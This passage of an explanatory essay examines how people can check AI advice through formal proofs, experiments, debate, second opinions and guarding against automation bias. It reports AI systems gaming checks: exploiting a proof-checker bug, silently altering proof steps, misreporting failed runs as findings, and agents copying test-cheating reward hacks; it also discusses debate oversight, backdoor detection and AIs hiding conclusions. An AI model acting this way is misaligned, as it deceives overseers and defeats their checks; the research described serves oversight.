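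The written argument can also differ from the one Lean checked. An AI that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when the kernel accepts the result, and it may repair or replace a step without reporting the change. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's formal proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its written proof. The formal proof still establishes the theorem, but an engineer who borrows a technique from the written version would be relying on something no machine has checked.

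### When the checker is wrong

Kernels, like other programs, have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited a missing check in the kernel. The same trick could have "proved" any statement.

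Kumar's proof also got past a slightly outdated version of nanoda, a separate checker, because of an unrelated bug. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) compares a second checker to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that breaks down whenever the first one does. Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants for decades, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. De Moura, who created Lean, is more hopeful because getting past both checkers required two different bugs, and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs.

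A second checker is more useful against accidental errors, which are very unlikely to trigger unrelated bugs in both checkers. An AI that searches for anything the checkers will accept is much more likely to find something that exploits both bugs, even if it has no wish to deceive anyone. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the same suspicion as malicious ones.

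Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving the bug report. By October they were distributing Lean with four additional kernels, as *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of these under close human supervision and proved that the kernel can't accept a contradiction if the set theory behind the proof is sound. The proof rules out programming mistakes in that kernel, but not in the software that runs it.

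Someone who receives an important AI-written proof can protect themselves by working in this order:

1. Write the formal statement personally, or give the job to someone who has not seen the proof.
2. Try the statement on easy cases, including zero and a few numbers with known answers.
3. Run a tool called comparator, which rebuilds the proof in isolation and confirms that it proves that exact statement.
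4. Recheck the proof with current versions of several kernels.
5. Compare the statement with the sentence in the report that people will act on.

The first step needs particular care if the statement has a blank for the AI to fill in. Reservoir, Lean's package index, warns that an AI asked to determine whether a conjecture is true can fill the blank with the conjecture itself. The AI then proves only that the conjecture is true exactly when the conjecture is true, and every tool accepts the proof.

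For most of these decisions, the hard part is stating the claim formally, before any proof begins. To write "the fungus is safe for bees" in Lean, someone must first define bees, spores and weather, and a proof doesn't cover anything those definitions omit. The designers' calculation for Castle Bravo would have passed a check in Lean, even though it left out the lithium-7 reaction.

### Experiments and expert review

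An experiment could have revealed the lithium-7 reaction, if anyone had thought to look for it. Experiments can correct an advisor and its users even when they all share a false belief, which neither a proof nor a second reading can do. What an experiment can reveal depends on its design. Suppose the ministry exposes 20 honeybee colonies to the fungus for one summer and none dies. This rules out a very high death rate among honeybees, but provides little evidence about bumblebees, cold springs or damage that appears in the second year. The ministry should therefore ask what result would have shown the fungus to be dangerous, and whether this trial could have produced it.

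AI systems now run experiments, and they can misread the results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran for Epoch AI, a research group. Astra limited the output length of the models it was testing so tightly that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who read only the report would have been misled, but opening a few of the failed runs would have revealed the cause.

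The pilot was part of a larger test. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by the standard they apply to one another's work, and the best two models met 65% of the requirements. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported in November on a newer group of six. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, though the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six reached the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

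In the research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings were important. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which should worry anyone who plans to save effort by letting an advisor grade itself. Epoch's staff caught these faults because they were judging the kind of work they do every week. A ministry that consults an advisor because it lacks such experts will catch fewer faults.

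Reviewers also find more when they know what to look for. In 2025 Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi gave 50 AI-written research documents to 13 experts and asked them to look for copied ideas. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it without credit. Automated plagiarism detectors did badly on these documents because the AI had kept the method but changed the wording. An ordinary reviewer, who assumes good faith and has only a few hours, would probably have missed many of these cases too.

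AI reviewers can be easier to satisfy. Also in 2025, Fengqing Jiang and colleagues had an AI write papers reporting experiments nobody had run, using tricks such as implausibly large improvements and carefully chosen comparisons. AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of them. Some reviewers noted signs of fabrication but still gave the paper a passing score. Current models are much stronger than the ones in that experiment, both as writers and as reviewers, so the 82% figure is out of date. But when reviewers notice a problem and don't act on it, the fix is easy: a rule that no paper is accepted while any doubt about its data is unresolved.

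Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah found in 2025 that auditors were far better at detecting faults in an AI-run project when they had its code and logs than when they had only the finished paper. In one of the faults they studied, a system tries many versions of an experiment and reports only the one with the best result. The paper looks sound because it describes a single successful run, and only the logs contain the others. Someone commissioning AI research should therefore require from the start a full record of every run, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

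### Debate between AI systems

If an answer is too long or too technical for its readers, another AI may be able to show them where it goes wrong. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed training AI systems to debate in front of a human judge. In a common version, the procedure works like this:

1. Two AI systems give different answers to a question.
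2. One of them supports its answer with a few smaller claims.
3. The other picks the claim it considers weakest and disputes it.
4. The first breaks the disputed claim into still smaller ones, and they continue until they reach a claim that the judge can check.
5. The judge names a winner. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser equally.

Suppose the first system says that the fungus can't harm bees because it dies above 33°C and beehives are warmer than that inside. The second replies that most wild bees nest in the ground, where it is cooler. An official who knows nothing about fungi can look that up in a few minutes. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one against an equally skilled opponent.

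Irving and colleagues supported this with a theorem and a small experiment. They proved that with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only short arguments could settle much harder problems by judging a debate than by reading a written solution. In the experiment, a simple program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59% of the time with random pixels and 89% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them.

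Real debaters aren't perfect, and in 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest one can take advantage of that. Suppose the question is whether a 600-digit number is prime. The dishonest debater says that it is, divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows from a standard test that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known computer could find them in a reasonable time. When the judge asks which range contains a factor, the honest debater can only guess.

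This is called an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither side can locate. With prime numbers, the honest debater could explain the test instead, but many subjects have no such shortcut. The judge can't reject every long argument either, because some are sound.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a remedy. The prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with that claim until they reach a claim the judge can decide.

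The estimator never has to find the flaw. If one step in 100 is false and nobody can tell which, it can give each step a 99% probability of being true. The prover can't find the flaw either, so it can't show that any particular probability is wrong.

The guarantee that honesty wins depends on a condition called stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the steps must not change the conclusion much. A chain of 100 independent steps that must all be true fails this test. If the probability of each step drops from 100% to 99%, the probability of the conclusion drops to

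0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

An argument that rests on several separate lines of evidence is more stable because it can still hold if one of them fails. But prover-estimator debate may fail to establish a true claim if the only known argument for it is long and fragile. This matters less in mathematics, where Lean can check fragile arguments of any length, than in strategy, where plans often depend on a dozen things going right and no comparable tool can check them.

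Experiments with weaker judges have had encouraging but uneven results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about stories that only the AI debaters could read and quote. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate and 60% without one. Weaker AI models acting as judges answered 76% and 48% correctly. The software marked genuine quotations, so judges could trust them regardless of which debater was arguing.

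In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested AI debate on controversial claims about COVID-19 and the climate. People judged the claims about 10% more accurately after a debate between two AI systems than after advice from a single one. The gain was about 15% for people who began with mainstream views but only about 5% for sceptics, who were more often wrong to begin with.

An AI is harder to supervise the more its skill exceeds its overseer's. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how often a weaker AI successfully oversaw a stronger one in four games. They set the difference in skill at 400 Elo points, which in chess would let the stronger player score about 91% of the points. The overseer succeeded in 52% of debates, but in only 10% of the cases where it had to spot a backdoor hidden in computer code.

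Debate therefore seems most useful when the decisive fact is small and the judge can verify it, as with the quotations and the ground-nesting bees. It can't reveal a fact that neither debater knows, and two copies of one model will often have the same gaps in their knowledge.

### Questions with no agreed method

Nobody knows what evidence would settle some questions, such as whether digital minds have interests that we must respect, or whether a generation should be allowed to fix its values permanently for everyone who comes later. Philosophers have argued about the principles behind such questions for centuries without agreeing on an answer or on how to find one. Grand strategy, the choice of a civilisation's overall aims and priorities, has a similar problem because we cannot rerun history to see how a different choice would have turned out.

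Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currencies, thinks that AI may be unreliable on philosophical questions even if it sincerely wants to help. In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Dai explained why he worries that the wisdom of leading AI systems may lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Developers can train a model on mathematics with a proof checker and on code with automatic tests, Dai argued, but in philosophy they have little besides people's opinions of the answers. Training on those opinions rewards persuasive arguments, whether or not they are right. Meanwhile the same systems speed up technology, which forces people to make philosophical choices sooner, and some of those choices will be permanent.

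Dai later added the worry that training an AI to be loyal may make it worse at philosophy. Nobody has settled what values are or whether objective moral truths exist, so a careful thinker should be unsure about both. An AI that takes seriously the possibility of an objective morality can't be certain that serving its users is right. Training that punishes any weakening of loyalty might therefore teach the AI to avoid this line of thought or to hide its conclusions. Dai presents this idea as recent and uncertain, and no experiment has confirmed it.

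Critics most often reply that philosophical ability will come with general ability. They argue that models are trained on the philosophical literature, that human feedback can refine what models learn from it, and that a system that excels at mathematical reasoning may well excel at ethical reasoning too. If it doesn't, they say, people will notice and decline to put it in charge, just as they would not use an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics.

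This reply is weaker than it looks. People notice bad mathematics because a proof fails or a bridge falls down, but bad philosophy has no such consequences until somebody acts on it, and philosophers can't agree on which of their colleagues are bad at it. One critic agrees that philosophy is hard to evaluate but doesn't think it is special in this respect, since people also struggle to tell a good economic policy from one that only looks good. Dai answers that a country can usually recover from a bad economic policy.

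A stronger reply is to compare the AI with the people who would otherwise decide. Political leaders are rarely good philosophers and often make poor strategic choices. If developers can train an AI to match the best human philosophers on today's questions, there is no obvious reason why it should do worse than humans on new ones. Dai agrees that humans are terrible at strategy, and has come to think that good strategic advice from AI could be especially valuable. Dai points out that philosophy might advance faster than science because it doesn't have to wait for experiments. But the comparison assumes that everyone gets the same AI, and Dai suspects that different systems will give their owners different answers.

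Another suggestion is to divide the work among several systems. One would do philosophical research without any role of its own to defend, another would plan on behalf of human institutions, and simpler tools would follow instructions. This might ease the conflict between loyalty and honest reasoning, because the system doing the philosophy would not have to be loyal to anyone, though people would still have to decide whether to believe its conclusions.

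The replies give good reasons to consult an AI on these questions, since it may well understand them better than the people asking, but they don't provide a way to tell when it is wrong. Users can partly check its answers by asking a question in several wordings to see whether the principle stays the same, or by asking what the principle implies in cases where almost everyone agrees. An advisor that fails these tests deserves less trust, but an advisor can be consistent and still be wrong. So if a government asks an AI whether to make its values permanent and gets a brilliant argument for doing so, it should still prefer any course that lets its successors change their minds.

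## Getting second opinions from advisors that share mistakes

People who can't check an answer themselves can ask for a second opinion. Nick Bostrom suggested a version of this for oracles in *Superintelligence* (2014). The keepers would build several oracles with slightly different code and information, and a simple program would show people an answer only if all the oracles gave it.

Getting second opinions works if the oracles would make different mistakes, but it may not work if they differ only slightly. Suppose an agriculture ministry asks five advisors whether its fungus is safe for wild bees. If all five have read the same studies, and none covered wild bees, the ministry will probably get the same wrong answer five times. Similarly, copies of one scheming system could all arrive at the same lie without communicating.

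### How many opinions a panel is worth

Suppose each advisor gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, a second advisor has a 10% chance of being wrong even when the first one is. The correlation between their errors, r, is 0 in that case and 1 if they are always wrong together. With r = 0.5, the chance that the second advisor is wrong when the first one is rises to

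0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55

The same number shows how much a whole panel is worth. Let p be the chance that each of n advisors is right. According to *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the share of advisors who are right has a variance of

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

For m independent advisors, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the panel is worth:

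m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten advisors with r = 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

| Advisors | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

However large the panel, it is never worth more than 1/r opinions.

Correlation also makes a unanimous answer less reassuring. Suppose three advisors, each wrong 10% of the time, all call the fungus safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that they are all wrong is about 0.14%. With r = 0.5, it is about 4.5%, according to a model from *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) in which some questions are harder for every advisor. Their agreement then cuts the risk of error by a little more than half, though the ministry might think it cuts the risk seventyfold.

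### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that both missed a question would choose the same wrong option a third of the time if they picked at random. They did so 60% of the time. In another collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

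Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, because exam questions often contain a tempting wrong option that people fall for too. But some pairs of models agreed on wrong answers much more than others. The overlap was higher between models that came from the same company, had the same architecture or were of similar size. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Among the 71 models, having the same developer raised the overlap by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

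Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend using a measure that subtracts the agreement two models would reach by chance, given their accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this.

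AI models also mark one another more leniently when they make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers, and each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of those from Meta's Llama model. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

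Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for independent opinions to a panel of nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. All nine gave the same answer for 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. People also disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings.

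A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the others often outvoted it. *Unanimously Bullish* reports that Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek shared a bullish bias. Their stock predictions had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to only 1.03 independent opinions.

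More opinions can still help. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) combined 15 models' forecasts on 254 prediction-market questions and concluded that crowds of models can show some of the wisdom of human crowds. The two largest studies of shared errors, one by Kim and colleagues and the other by Goel and colleagues, used models from early 2025 or before. Today's models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes overlap more if the earlier trend has continued.

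Nobody has fully explained why models make the same mistakes, but developers train them on much of the same internet text and use similar methods to make them helpful. Choosing models from different companies may therefore achieve little. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from a different model family shared just as many errors with the model it was checking as one from the same family. The most useful checker was the one with the least overlap in errors. It improved accuracy by 10 percentage points, compared with 3 for the checker with the most overlap. Pairing a cautious model with a decisive one produced the least overlap, though the experiment tried only six combinations.

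In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to choose a varied panel of models in advance. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's replies compressed together, since replies with a similar structure compress better. Pairs that were less alike on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Majority votes by five-model panels chosen with this measure produced about 10% fewer wrong answers than votes by equally capable panels. This gain is modest, given that the researchers picked the most varied of half a million possible panels.

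### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. To make critical software more reliable, some had separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. Voting works best if the versions fail independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

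Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar signals whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and could not discuss the task with each other. The researchers then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, when independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed at once in two cases. Programs from both universities shared faults, as did the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer.

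Some parts of the problem were probably hard for everyone in the same way. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. Supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it.

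Forty years later, AI produced much the same result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of them wrote a program that passed the entry test. In a million cases, at least two programs failed together 429 times, against an expected 115. The most common mistake concerned the smallest circle that can contain three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form a flat triangle. This mistake occurred with several coding tools and in all three programming languages.

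Voting still helped a good deal. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three voting by majority failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but the worst group failed only 419 times. Voting corrected mistakes that only one program in a group made, but not those that most of the group shared.

A second advisor might have helped in the case of the Chinese ship if the chatbot made up the nuclear components, because another model would probably not have made up the same cargo. But if a misleading document caused the error, a second model that read the same document could easily have repeated it.

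### Answering before seeing other answers

Advisors that see one another's work too early can lose what independence they have. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents built on six models. The agents had to write programs and run them through a set of tests, one of which was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. It could, for instance, write code that detected the faulty test and printed the expected answer.

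When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. Of those that saw only honest work in the record, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted. Marking a cheat as rejected gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

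Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Warnings from honest agents also helped, but mainly before anyone had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record contained no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% when it listed the cheat as accepted.

These experiments studied rule-breaking on programming problems, so it is only a guess that advisors would copy one another's honest mistakes in the same way. The guess is plausible because an accepted answer gives an advisor a ready-made method and a reason to think the method is good enough. An advisor that reads an approved report on the fungus might adopt its approach, including its failure to consider wild bees.

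Starting a new conversation reduces the influence of earlier work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation. Among fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% for agents whose first problem came with an empty record.

AI systems in a debate have to see each other's arguments, but each can commit to an answer beforehand so that people can tell whether the debate changed it.

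### When everyone asks the same few models

Suppose 100 countries use forecasts of their wheat harvests to decide how much grain to store. Independent errors would largely cancel out across the countries. But if the countries all consult the same few models, their forecasts may all be wrong in the same direction, leaving no country able to help the rest, as with the ministries that shared one advisor.

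Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, show why adding more participants doesn't solve this. If N forecasts each have an error with variance σ², and r is the average correlation between errors, their average error has a variance of

(1 − r)σ²/N + rσ²

Only the part divided by N shrinks as more countries join. If each country's forecast is typically off by 10%, the average of 100 independent forecasts is typically off by 1%. If the forecasts' errors have a correlation of r = 0.5, the average is typically off by about 7%, and adding a thousand more countries would barely reduce that.

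Ross and colleagues measured this effect in seven models' responses to 64 trading scenarios. Combining even an unlimited number of such models would have removed only about half the variance of a single one. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. In a simulated market, AI traders with accurate information kept prices closer to the true value than random traders did. But when every AI trader read the same false commentary that undervalued the shares by 25–30%, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

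Everyone can therefore end up worse off after switching to a better advisor. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showing that this can happen even if the new algorithm is better than every alternative each user had. In the 2026 paper's simulated freight market, AI shippers begin in extreme agreement, but prices and capacity respond to their choices, so how long the agreement lasts depends on how the market works. When countries all release the same fungus, no price rises in response to discourage them.

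A simulation by Kim and colleagues suggests that shared judgements could also shut people out of work. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% received none, though some of these applicants may have been unsuitable. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that using a single algorithm makes such exclusion more likely, and they warn against a quick analogy with farms that plant a single crop. That dispute is about how opportunities are divided among applicants, whereas the danger with a single crop such as wheat is a shortage everywhere at once.

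People could also absorb the models' errors into their own judgement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for this in forecasts on 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Human forecasts moved no closer to the models' answers than new information would explain. But the study was too small to detect a modest effect, and many of the later forecasts probably dated from early 2023, when few people had used chatbots for long.

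### A procedure for second opinions

An organisation can't make its advisors fully independent, but it can avoid making them more alike than necessary. Before a decision that it could not reverse, the ministry with the fungus could proceed as follows:

1. **Developer:** choose models from several developers, and use old questions with known answers to measure how often the models are wrong together.
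2. **Data:** give one advisor the published studies, another the raw results of the field trials, and a third only what is known about related fungi.
3. **Method:** have one advisor calculate how far the spores will travel, another examine past releases of new organisms, and a third look for any way the fungus could kill bees.
4. **Wording:** put the question in several ways, none of which reveals what the ministry hopes to hear.
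5. **People:** consult experts who have not seen the AI systems' answers.
6. **Separate records:** start a new conversation for each advisor, and store every answer before anyone compares them.
7. **Reasons:** compare the evidence behind the answers. If five advisors rely on one study, count them as one opinion, and do the same with several safety studies of an AI model that all rely on one test.

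Comparing models' answers with people's can reveal errors that the models share. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified 100 examples of students making mistakes in mathematics lessons. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76–0.78 with one another but only 0.52–0.60 with the human consensus. Without the human answers, the models' agreement could have been mistaken for accuracy.

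People are not completely independent of the models either. Spiro found that human forecasters' biases on five topics already resembled the models' before ChatGPT appeared, perhaps because the models had learned them from human writing. Five topics are too few to be sure. The experts are most useful if they have evidence that the models lack, such as their own observations of wild bees.

If all the advisors agree, the ministry should become only slightly more confident. The correlation it measured on old questions is an average, and it could be close to 1 on a question where every advisor lacks the same fact. Their agreement therefore doesn't justify skipping the trial on one small island.

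Disagreement between advisors is a reason to stop. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its wing slats and flaps. If their results differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to land safely. Swedish railways also used two programs for signalling and turned the lights red if the results differed. Nobody had to work out which program was right, because each system had a safe state to return to. The ministry also has a safe state to return to, as long as it keeps the fungus in the laboratory.

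The ministry should then find out why the advisors disagree instead of counting votes, since the lone dissenter may be right. If the dissenter had data on ground-nesting bees, the ministry knows what to test next. If a copying error caused the disagreement, the ministry can correct it and ask again. Waiting can mean losing more crops to the pest, but the ministry can protect the harvest in the meantime with reversible measures.

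## Keeping the people who decide able to reject the advice

A check on an AI's advice prevents a disaster only if the people who receive the result are willing to reject the advice. An agriculture ministry can collect excellent second opinions about a fungus it plans to release and still release it, because the minister trusted the first advisor and only skimmed the other opinions.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement, leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, as when a doctor treats a healthy patient because software reported a tumour. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a doctor overlooks a visible tumour that the software failed to mark. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes an older definition that attributes both to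 people letting the machine's signals replace "vigilant information seeking and processing". The officers who believed a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo made an error of commission, while a ministry that never considers wheat rust because its advisor left it out makes an error of omission.

In 2012 Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed the research on this bias, much of it about software that helps doctors make decisions. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they recorded how often the bias occurred, what made it more likely and what reduced it, and concluded that heavy reliance on automated advice could lead people to adopt wrong judgements. *Black Box Warning* describes one example, a study in which doctors using software that reads heart traces accepted its mistaken diagnoses of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and some patients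 received drugs they didn't need.

That software printed a short verdict, whereas a chatbot also explains its verdict fluently. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent explanations make mistakes more persuasive, but found no study that tested this directly.

### What wrong advice does to professionals

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with mammograms that produced some of the largest losses. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had prepared. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

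| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of its ratings wrong after a wrong suggestion. The experiment measures how people respond to a wrong suggestion, not how often they would receive one, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

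*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically, which should have made them harder to mislead. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted them. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the others.

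Only half of the recommendations in the first group had errors. If the other three cases were unaffected, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. Some of that loss isn't automation bias, because the comparison group received correct advice. A doctor who spotted a planted error and worked alone would still have lacked the help the comparison group got.

Other research does compare wrong advice with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals much less accurate than they were without AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, the purest form of automation bias occurred about 7% of the time. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to tell. It seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

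These figures differ so much partly because the mammogram figures cover only cases in which the machine's suggestion was wrong, while a rate across all decisions also counts the many cases in which it was right. Wrong advice is also harder to reject when checking it takes more work, which is a problem for a ministry whose questions take years to check.

Advice that is usually right can still do more good than harm. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 doctors questions about skin disease. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. That result is good for a clinic, but if one of the 23 were a decision to release the fungus, no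 number of corrections elsewhere would make up for it.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

Military experiments show who is more likely to defer to advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

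Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that beginners distrust AI, people who know a little overestimate how well they understand it, and people who know more have learned its limits.

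A changed answer was not necessarily a mistake, because some of the advice was right. The upper end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Skill at the task made a similar difference. Participants who had identified every aircraft in the practice rounds changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, while those who had identified none did so over 25% of the time. A ministry choosing someone to review advice about a fungus should therefore probably prefer a good ecologist to an AI enthusiast.

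Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong and the aircraft's features were visible enough to check, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%. This is encouraging, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. They were also better at identifying aircraft to begin with, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The experiment could not measure errors of omission.

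Rejecting good advice can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. In 2003 the opposite happened with Patriot air-defence missiles. According to Horowitz and Kahn, faulty automated identification and a habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings contributed to two accidents that killed three people. No single instruction to trust the machine more or less would have been right for both crews.

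### Strategic advice in war games

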